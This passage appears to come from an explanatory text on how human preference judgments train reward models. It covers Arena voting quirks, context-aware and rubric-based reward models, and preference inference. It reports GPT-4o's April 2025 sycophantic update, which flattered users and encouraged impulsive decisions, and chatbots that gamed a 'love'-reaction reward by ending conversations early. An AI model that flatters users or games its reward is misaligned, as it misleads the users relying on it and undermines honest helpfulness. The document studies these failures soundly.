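Labs release several sizes of a model and then update each one, so chatbots come in families of near-copies. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used these families to test the one-score assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The 129 models are long out of date, but the test is about how people vote. Before looking at any votes, the researchers labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, any other two models from one lab, or unrelated.

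One of their examples is Llama 3, which Meta released in large (70B) and small (8B) versions. To predict how often the large model should beat the small one, they compared both models' records against the same opponents. If the large model beats an opponent 55% of the time and the small one beats it 45% of the time, the gap between them is 0.40 in log-odds, and the large model should beat the small one about 60% of the time. Averaged over all shared opponents, the prediction was 60.3%. The large model actually won 64.7% of the 7,797 direct votes that were not ties, with a sampling error of about half a percentage point. In log-odds, the predicted gap was 0.42 and the actual gap was 0.61, about 1.45 times as large.

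To measure this across all pairs, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

logit P(i beats j) = k × (sᵢ − sⱼ)

The logit is the log-odds, and sᵢ and sⱼ are the two models' scores. k was set at 1 for unrelated models and estimated for each kind of related pair. A k above 1 means votes are more one-sided than the scores imply, though an even split stays even and the favourite doesn't change. The estimates were 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for sizes of one model (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

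Debreu's argument predicts this pattern, which is strongest for the most closely related models. But the estimate for versions is based on only 17 pairs of models.

### Noise that cancels

One explanation goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 described each judgment as a comparison of two noisy impressions. A voter's impression of an answer is the model's score plus noise, which covers everything that makes this answer to this prompt more or less appealing than usual. If two models share a habit, such as opening with a long list, a voter who dislikes lists marks both down by about the same amount. The dislike cancels when the voter compares answers from those two models, but it adds noise when the voter compares either one with a model that writes differently.

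If the noise has the same standard deviation σ for every model and a correlation of ρ between two models, the difference between the impressions they make has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). A model that is better by half of σ will win 64% of votes if the noise is uncorrelated and 69% if ρ is 0.47, because the correlation makes the difference less noisy. That correlation corresponds to a k of 1.37. Models from different labs probably still share some habits, in which case the correlation between versions must be higher than 0.47.

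The wording of the answers gives some support to this account. In a newer set of 135,634 votes from 2025, Bakshi and colleagues measured how many words two models' answers shared, giving more weight to rare words. Each standard deviation of extra similarity was associated with a k about 12% higher, and after they controlled for wording, knowing which models were related added almost nothing. In a set of votes from 2024, similar formatting was the best predictor, but knowing which models were related still added information. In both sets, similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor than similarity of wording or formatting. These are correlations, and shared training could produce both the similar wording and whatever else makes the votes more decisive.

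Differences among voters could produce the same pattern even if every voter has stable preferences. Suppose half of the voters like one lab's chatty style and add 2 to the score of any answer from that lab, while the other half dislike it and subtract 2. Apart from style, the lab's old model scores the same as a rival's model, and its new model scores 0.5 higher. Every voter follows the Bradley-Terry rule.

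| Contest | Fans | Critics | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model beats rival | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| New model beats rival | 92% | 18% | 55% |
| New model beats old model | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The results against the rival imply that the new model should beat the old one 55% of the time, but it wins 62%. No voter in this example constructs a preference or changes their mind. Bakshi and colleagues accept that Arena votes cannot distinguish this explanation from one in which the similarity of two answers changes how a person compares them. The votes therefore show that one score per model gives the wrong odds between related models, but not that any individual voter violates Luce's axiom.

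### Ties, prompts and timing

The main analysis leaves out ties, which could distort it. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, but 35% between unrelated models. If people who barely notice a difference vote for a tie, the remaining votes will come from people who saw a clear difference. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with ties included and tested several other explanations.

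| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win for each model | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Prompts about code only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Same mix of prompts as unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| A new score for each model every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks after each launch left out | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
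| Votes from 2025 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

Every estimate is above 1, but the estimate for versions depends heavily on how ties are handled. Voters seem either to call near-copies equal or to clearly favor one.

Timing was a concern because Arena frequently shows a new model just after its launch, often against its predecessor. If related models were mostly compared with each other in different weeks from their other comparisons, changes in the models or voters over time could look like decisiveness. Using weekly scores removes most of this problem and hardly changes the result. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other showed no effect, with a k of 0.99.

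Related models might also be good at the same subjects, much as the chatty models appealed to the same voters. Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and scored each model separately on each topic, but the multipliers did not shrink. This reduces the concern but does not remove it, because two prompts on the same topic can still favour different models.

The results from the 2025 votes, which involve newer models, are in the same direction. Together, the three 2025 estimates differ from the plain model's predictions, but there are too few votes to establish any one of them firmly.

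### The ranking and the odds

This has almost no effect on the leaderboard. When the researchers refitted the 2024 scores with the multipliers, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.9999. Models moved by an average of 2.2 points on Arena's scale, none moved by more than 8, and no two versions or sizes of a model swapped places. As with the wine prices, the distortion makes the numbers wrong but preserves the order. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so votes between related ones have little influence on the scores.

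Plain scores get the odds between related models wrong by a modest amount. On held-out votes, the log-odds implied by these scores were about 9% too close to zero, so a predicted win rate of 60% should have been about 61%. The error is smaller than the multipliers suggest, partly because most related pairs share only a lab and direct votes between related models had already helped to set the scores.

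The error matters most to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted multipliers, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes the lab collected.

A developer could instead correct the odds, but the correction has to transfer too. Bakshi and colleagues learned multipliers from older votes and applied them unchanged to relatives in newer ones. In all four tests, the plain odds had been 3 to 11% too close to even, while the corrected odds were too lopsided. On the 2025 votes, the corrected odds predicted winners only slightly better, and the interval for the improvement included both a loss and a gain. A correction based on the similarity of the answers got the average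 size of the odds about right in 2025, but its improvement in predicting winners could also have been due to chance. The corrections did better at predicting how often relatives would tie.

### Three answers at once

Arena shows two answers at a time, so its votes can't show how support for one answer changes when a third answer, similar to its rival, is added. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with AI judges instead of people. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four other models made 138,400 judgments, each picking the best of two or three answers. In the key comparison, a judge saw answers from one model, a model unrelated to it, and a third model that was either related to the first or an unrelated model of similar strength.

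When the third answer came from a relative, the log-odds of the outsider over the original model rose by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), equivalent to a shift from an even split to 52.5% for the outsider. The relative took most of its votes from the original model, as Debreu would have expected.

Much of the shift disappeared when the researchers compared choices on the same prompt. The average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09, and was clear for only two of the four judges. Related models tended to do well on the same prompts, so part of the original shift may come from pooling different prompts, as with the pooled fans and critics in the earlier example.

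Evidence from people is more limited. In the PRISM dataset, ratings of two versions of the same model shown together had a correlation of 0.50 after allowing for each model's average, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. This is consistent with shared noise. But when people chose the best reply, one version clearly took votes from the other in only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

### From models to single answers

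An Arena score summarises a model's answers to thousands of prompts. A reward model scores one answer to one prompt, so an error from pooling prompts need not affect it. Bakshi and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not show that reward models fail.

The Chatbot Arena votes suggest a hypothesis about reward models, which developers often train on pairs of answers from the same chatbot as well as pairs from different chatbots. Two answers from the same chatbot are about as similar as two answers can be. If people judge similar pairs more decisively, a reward model that treats every choice alike will misjudge how much better some answers are than others. Those gaps affect reinforcement learning even when the model ranks the answers correctly.

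The researchers looked for this in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, most of them summaries of Reddit posts. Votes between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as votes between a human's summary and a model's. But in the part of the data used to train reward models, the ratio was 1.02, which is compatible with no effect. Judgments were also less decisive when the summaries were closer in meaning, which is the reverse of the Arena pattern. The researchers call the test inconclusive.

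## Reward models used on tasks and criteria they were not trained for

Developers often reuse a reward model for tasks its training judgments did not cover. A model trained on votes about general chat may have to score both legal drafts and lessons for teenagers, and the best answer to the same question will differ between the two.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to such differences. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 ordinary prompts, in styles that varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each answer, describing a situation in which that answer would be the best. For a question about armed robbery, one new prompt comes from someone who needs a precise definition for legal documents, and another from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers.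 Each new prompt also has two paraphrases.

A reward model that ignored the situation would rank the four answers in the same order every time. Each answer is right for one of the four prompts, so this model would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the right answer out of four exactly a quarter of the time. The table compares that baseline with some of the 24 model configurations that Zhou and Li tested.

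| Model | How it judges | Right answer beats a wrong one | Right answer ranked first of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model that outputs a score | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Chatbot that ranks all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Chatbot that scores each from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
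| Ignoring the situation | Fixed order | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The first two rows hold the best pairwise and best-of-four results of all 24. The best reward models therefore respond to the situation, but a developer who used one to choose among four answers would get the wrong one about half the time. Pairwise accuracy understates this problem because the right answer must win three comparisons to rank first. If the three were independent, 70% accuracy would give a success rate of only 34%. The actual rate is higher because a high-scoring answer tends to win all its comparisons.

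The consistency figures in the last column are harder to interpret, because a model that ignored the situation would be perfectly consistent. They are only useful in combination with accuracy. The chatbots that ranked all four answers at once were much less consistent than the scoring models, but Zhou and Li shuffled the answers before showing them, so some of the changes in their rankings may come from the order of the answers and not from the wording of the prompt. When chatbots scored each answer separately, some small ones got far fewer than half of the comparisons right, probably because they often gave two answers the same score out of ten and Zhou and Li counted ties as errors.

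Language models wrote all of RMGAP's prompts and answers and did most of the quality checks, though the researchers inspected a random 20% of the data. An answer counts as correct because a model wrote the prompt to fit it. RMGAP therefore measures how well reward models pick up on a described situation. It is still unknown whether lawyers and youth workers would choose the answers marked correct.

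### Where reward models disagree most

Another way to find failures is to look for answers that two reward models score very differently. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, did this with ten reward models and 1,000 prompts, each answered by five chatbots. They rescaled every reward model's scores to between 0 and 1. If one model gives two answers 0.9 and 0.3 while another gives them 0.4 and 0.7, the gaps are +0.6 and −0.3, which differ by 0.9. For each pair of reward models, the researchers kept the ten pairs of answers with the largest difference, for a total of 450.

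Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then picked the better answer in each pair. As a check, three researchers judged 200 pairs, and their majority verdict matched Claude's on 94.5% of them. The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, matched Claude's choice on 91.6% of the disputed pairs that involved it. Four of the ten reward models also appear in RMGAP, where their ranking is very different.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy in RMGAP | Agreement with Claude on disputed pairs |
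|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 24.9% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 44.1% |

The researchers deliberately picked pairs on which the model disagreed with another model, so an agreement rate of 24.9% doesn't mean that it is usually wrong. But these pairs were not close calls. On ordinary pairs of chatbot answers, people's rate of agreement with one another, or with an AI judge, rarely gets close to 95%. Brocai and Becker's argument that errors on close pairs do little harm therefore hardly applies to these reward models.

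Some of the reordering may come from the standard Claude applied. In one disputed pair, both answers to a question about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff explain that mass suicide among lemmings is a myth. A Skywork model scored the shorter answer higher, while Claude chose the fuller one. Luo and colleagues treat the Skywork model's preference as a bias towards short answers, though a reader in a hurry might agree with it. Claude's instructions listed both depth and conciseness and left it to balance them. The ranking held up well when the researchers varied the judge, the number of pairs and the random sampling, but they don't report varying the instructions.

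They also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of Claude's verdicts on the hardest disagreements. Its overall accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, with gains in mathematics and in handling ties, but its accuracy in the "Focus" category fell from 64.2% to 58.8%.

### Hidden context

A reward model can't adjust for factors missing from its input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is not part of that input. Examples include the judge's identity, her instructions, the day, and random error in her impression of an answer. The elicitation format is also hidden context if the training data do not record it.

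The researchers proved that, with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average share of the vote against all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns a point for every option ranked below it.

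Suppose a medical question has three answers: a plain one, a technical one, and a mixed one that explains the technical terms. The contractors can't tell from the prompt who is asking. Some 55% of them imagine a patient and rank the answers plain, mixed, technical. The other 45% imagine a doctor and rank them mixed, technical, plain.

| Answer | Share against plain | Share against mixed | Share against technical | Average |
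|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Mixed | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Technical | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The reward model gives the mixed answer the highest score, although a majority chose the plain answer over it. If the data did not include the technical answer, the plain answer would score highest. The compromise might well be the best choice for a mixed audience, but it is the wrong one for a website for patients, and more votes from the same contractors would not correct the error.

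Averaging votes can also hide how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. If most of its users are well off, they will vote for other content over information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot will then learn to leave that information out, which benefits the majority slightly and harms the students who need it.

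The unstated standard varies between real datasets too. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the traits that people's choices favoured in three of them. Annotators clearly favoured more polite answers in PRISM and MultiPref, but votes in general Arena data showed almost no such tendency. The datasets differ in their users, prompts and chatbots as well as in their procedures, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible. A reward model trained on any one of them would learn how much people favoured politeness in that dataset, without any record of where the preference came from.

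Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. They tried it on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Answers on which the two standards conflict get a wide range of scores. When the researchers penalised such answers, the reward model favoured answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training) much less often. A developer can tell from a wide range that the context matters, but she still has to find out which context applies.

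### Giving the model the context

The most direct reply is to make the context part of the input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the task into two steps, which are to work out the context and then to judge the answers within it. They derived a limit on the total error from the errors in the two steps. Let Δ be the true gap between two answers' scores in the actual context c, let Δ̂(c) be the gap that the reward model predicts for that context, and let ĉ be the context that the model assumes. Then

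error ≤ |Δ − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term is the error the model would make even if it were given the correct context. The second is the additional error from using the wrong context.

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue without saying that the explanation is for a ten-year-old. For a child, the answer with the bouncing ball should score 1 point higher than the more exact answer. The reward model would predict a difference of 0.8 for a child and −1.5 for a physics student. If it scores the answers for a child, its error is 0.2. If it scores them for a student, its error is 2.5, of which 2.3 comes from using the wrong audience. In that case, adding a sentence to the prompt that says who the explanation is for would help much more than a better estimate of what children like.

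This only works if reward models' scores depend on the added sentence. To test that, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to build a dataset of reasonable preference reversals, with more than 20,000 examples. Each prompt comes with two answers and two contexts, and switching the context reverses which answer is better. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, an answer about nutrition and history is better for a student's nutrition class, while an answer about sales is better for a business competition. The context is either a one-line criterion or a short scenario like these. A reward model that ignores the context would be right half the time, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from using the context.

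The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on these examples and some ordinary preference data. They also tested it on Multifaceted Bench, a dataset from other researchers in which a system prompt provides the context.

| | One-line criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model before fine-tuning, no context | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Reward model before fine-tuning, with context | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
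| Reward model after fine-tuning, with context | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with context | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The models are old, but the pattern is useful. Even the ordinary reward model used context well without being trained to, and fine-tuning improved it greatly. The improvement was smaller on the outside dataset, which is the fairer test. People agreed with the labels on 95 to 97% of a small sample of the new data, so the task was easy by design.

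Reward models sometimes failed to adjust their scores to a context that conflicted with their usual judgments. Pitis and colleagues added a request for bad answers to Chatbot Arena prompts, along with an instruction to score those answers highly. The fine-tuned model normally agreed with Arena voters 77.2% of the time, so it should have agreed about 23% of the time if it fully followed the instruction. With the added text, it agreed 51.8% of the time, and the model before fine-tuning agreed 64.8% of the time.

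Inferring an unstated context proved harder than using a stated one. When GPT-4 guessed a context for each Arena prompt from the prompt and the two answers, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the voter had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%. The 90.9% figure is too high, because a context written with knowledge of the vote can reveal the vote.

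Earlier choices by the same person may help a model predict later ones. The researchers invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo make choices as each user would. The fine-tuned model predicted 52.8% of these choices without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two earlier choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. But real people may be less predictable than these invented users, who each had one fixed profile behind every choice, much as the simulated judge in Metz and colleagues' experiments had one fixed reward.

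### Written criteria

Newer reward models take their judging criteria as a written instruction. *RewardAnything*, by Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), introduced a model that takes a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. A principle might favour concise language without jargon, or an encouraging tone. The researchers wrote 200 principles, using 150 for training and keeping 50 for a benchmark called RABench. Four AI judges ranked the answers for both sets, and two people checked each benchmark ranking.

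The model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly on principles it had not seen in training. The small language model it was built from scored 71.3%, and three conventional reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%. When the researchers removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy fell to 67.4%. GPT-4.1, a much more powerful model, reached 82.5%, but it had been one of the four judges used to produce the rankings. The two people who checked each ranking were shown it, so they may have accepted some orders that they would not have produced themselves.

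A written principle can also correct a bias from training data. RM-Bench includes hard cases in which the wrong answer is longer and better formatted than the right one. Yu and colleagues told every model to put factual accuracy before style and length. Their model got 84.4% of the hard cases right, compared with 52.6% for a conventional Skywork reward model given the same instruction. The language model it was built from got 74.4%, so their training accounts for only part of the lead. Principles with clear priorities and structured rules generally worked better, so developers who adopt written criteria still have to test different wordings on the model.

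Someone also has to choose the criteria. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much that choice matters. They collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, in which the worse answer often looked more impressive, and had experts write a checklist for each prompt without seeing the answers. AI judges then compared the answers in each pair using no checklist, their own checklist, or the experts' checklist.

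| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Experts' checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

In Pitis and colleagues' terms, most of the error came from inferring the context. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The experts' checklist gives credit for asking for the rate, while the AI-written one gives credit for correct arithmetic, so the judge chose an answer that assumed 3%. Generating more checklists, or revising them repeatedly, did not close the gap between the AI-written and expert checklists.

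The gap would probably be smaller on everyday prompts, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that mislead judges. Even with the experts' checklists, the judges were wrong about one time in six. Sometimes a judge noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

Training may make reward models less dependent on good criteria. *C2* (2026) trains them with both helpful and misleading checklists. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 78.5% across several tests, matching a similar reward model that received its checklists from a language model four times the size. This training reduces the harm from a bad checklist, but something still has to supply the criteria.

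### Context that nobody writes down

A developer can only state a context that she knows about. She can easily write that an explanation is for teenagers, or that accuracy comes before style. She could also record whether each judgment came from a comparison or a separate rating, which matters because the two can favour different answers. But if all the training judgments came from comparisons, the label would never vary, and the reward model could not learn how people would have rated the answers separately. Learning this requires judgments in both formats, preferably of the same answers.

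Other influences leave no record. A contractor may rate an answer highly because the previous one was terrible, or because the slider started near the top. Asking her would not reliably reveal this, since the choice-blindness experiment gives reason to doubt that people can list everything that shaped a judgment. Recording the exact wording of a question is also not enough if people interpret identical questions differently, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn.

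The two-step method also assumes that the answers have one true gap once the context is fixed. Specifying "for a ten-year-old" may not fix the context, because the contractor's preference could still depend on the format even with the same child in mind. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the general point that feedback is only as informative as the process that elicited it. Written criteria help most when people agree on what the task is for and the only problem is that the developer has not given the reward model that information.

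### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind in a commercial chatbot may be an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. The details come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

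Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. A small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test that compared it with the old one, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk with each new model at length, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and chose to launch.

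The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

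OpenAI is much less certain about the cause than about these events. Its early assessment is that the changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of its accounts reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

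A mismatch of contexts would explain much of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down just after reading an answer, when agreement is pleasant and any bad advice has not yet caused trouble. The reward signal then shaped the chatbot's behaviour everywhere, including in long conversations about personal problems. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, supports this explanation by saying that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

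The mismatch would also explain why the user trial did not reveal the sycophancy. OpenAI judged A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If flattery wins approval at first reading, it will raise the ratings in the trial for the same reason it raised the reward in training. The expert testers, by contrast, talked to the model at length and compared its behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

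The same facts would also fit if many users consistently like agreeable answers, a week later as well as at the time. In that case the thumbs signal measured their preference correctly, and the conflict was between what users like and what OpenAI thinks is good for them. OpenAI could have told the two explanations apart by asking the same users to judge the same answers again later, but it doesn't report having done so.

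Human feedback rewards agreement more in some datasets than in others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded 41,783 comparisons from three datasets by how far each answer validated the user. The more validating answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, but by only 1.5 points in Community Alignment. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, people will correctly favour answers that agree with those claims, but a reward model may still learn that agreement is good in general.

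*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users would give a chatbot's message a "love" reaction. Users tended to give these reactions as a friendly way to end a conversation. Chatbots trained on the reward model's scores said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained version answered gibberish with "Bye!" and sometimes repeated it turn after turn. The researchers suggest pursuing love reactions only while a separate helpfulness score stays high.

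## What could make a transfer legitimate

Predicting a judgment accurately doesn't by itself give a good reason to act on it. A reward model that predicted "love" reactions perfectly would still have trained the chatbot to say goodbye too soon. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who asks users whether they would personally enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Their answers may be sincere and stable, but they don't show whether the same users think a chatbot should do this, all things considered.

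The problem is harder when the judgments conflict. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get her deposit back from her landlord. Answer A gives a clear plan in a warm tone. Answer B gives the same plan in drier prose, then adds the deadline for making a claim and a long list of exceptions, most of which don't apply to her. When users see one answer at a time, 88% give A a thumbs-up and 73% give B one. When they see both together, 73% choose B. A developer deciding which answer the chatbot should give could reason in at least four ways, which don't all favor the same one.

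### A stable preference behind biased reports

Perhaps users have a stable preference between A and B, and each format distorts it. The developer should then model the distortion and correct for it to recover the preference. Mellers and colleagues took this view of choosing and pricing, and Plott's discovered preference hypothesis also assumes that people have stable preferences to discover.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, worked out a general way to do this. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never sees the set. A "grounding function", ψ, translates each option into behaviour that a reward function, r, can score. The probability that the person picks option c is then

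P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(β × r(ψ(option))) over all the options

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. For two chatbot answers and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a person who switches off a robot, the options are switching it off and leaving it alone. Jeon and colleagues ground the first as the robot staying where it is and the second as the robot finishing what it was doing, so pressing the switch is evidence that staying put was better.

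This approach is attractive because one reward function can serve every format. A developer who knows the options and the grounding for a new format can predict people's judgments in that format before collecting any of them.

It also removes some apparent conflicts. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish behaviour relative to what they expected. They therefore treat feedback as a choice between what the robot did (thumbs-up) and what the person expected (thumbs-down). Suppose users expect an answer worth 0, and answers A and B are worth 2 and 3. A would get a thumbs-up from 88% of users when shown alone, but would lose 73% of comparisons with B. These results are consistent, because B would get a thumbs-up from 95% of users when shown alone.

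In the deposit example, though, B does worse than A when shown alone. Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind but the same reward function for all. Suppose the developer has equal numbers of votes on A, on B and on the pair, sets every β to 1, and gives the expected answer a score of 0. The best fit then gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 1.7. It predicts that 77% of users will like A alone, 84% will like B alone, and 62% will choose B over A. This order is correct for comparisons but wrong for separate votes.

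Adjusting β can't solve this, because the better answer remains the most likely choice at any positive β. The developer has to add a bias to the model of the user, such as extra weight on warmth when users have nothing to compare an answer with. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, a robot could infer a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand.

### One action, two opposite motives

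In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why behaviour alone can't reveal a person's biases. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which contains all her biases and turns what she wants into what she does. An observer sees only her behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

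In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a hand of poker. Her hand is so strong that she loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. If she is judging by the cards, she expects to win, so she wants the money. But she may be judging by Bob's confidence, in which case she expects to lose and may want to flatter him by letting him win. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite desires, depending on how she estimates Bob's hand.

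For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An observer can reverse the sign of the reward function and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is identical in every situation and no further observation can distinguish the two explanations. In practice, we could learn what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already assume a great deal about how people think when we interpret them this way.

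When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule for every situation. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, but they support this only with informal arguments.

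The deposit example has the same problem on a small scale. In log-odds, the separate votes put A ahead by 1 and the comparisons put B ahead by 1. The table shows three ways to divide the error between the two methods.

| Which format is biased | Bias towards A in separate votes | Bias towards B in comparisons | Better answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate votes only | 2 | 0 | B, by 1 |
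| Comparisons only | 0 | 2 | A, by 1 |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | Neither |

All three explanations fit the votes perfectly, so the developer can't use the votes to choose between them. She needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a premise about what people want or what counts as a mistake. She can't get this premise from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because people must share some assumptions of this kind if they judge one another's motives and mistakes all the time and often agree.

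Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this assumption, most mistakes come from saving effort, and decisions people have thought about for longer deserve more weight. A user who sees only A would have to research tenancy law to discover that the deadline is missing, whereas B states it. The assumption therefore suggests that the separate votes are mistaken and that B is better. This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the assumption as well as the votes, so the developer has to be able to defend the assumption.

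Even a bias that everyone recognises can be hard to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring. To correct for it, an observer would have to know how far an arbitrary number had moved a particular person's price for each product.

### Preferences that belong to contexts

Slovic asked what a preference is if different procedures rank the same options differently. One reply is that people have preferences only relative to a context. Users prefer A when they read one answer and B when they compare two, and on this view neither preference is a distorted version of the other. A reward model trained on votes on answers shown one at a time then applies to screens that show one answer. Since most chatbots show one answer at a time, the developer should choose A.

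The best argument for this view is that it treats judges' answers as answers to the question as they understood it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that contractors usually judge how good something is of its kind, such as how well a response follows instructions, rather than how good it is overall or for the user's life as a whole. In a narrow task such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people usually know how to trade one quality against another, so a single score can summarise their judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect such scores to guide behaviour reasonably well in that task but not to generalise beyond it. The view also doesn't rely on a hidden ranking that no format reveals.

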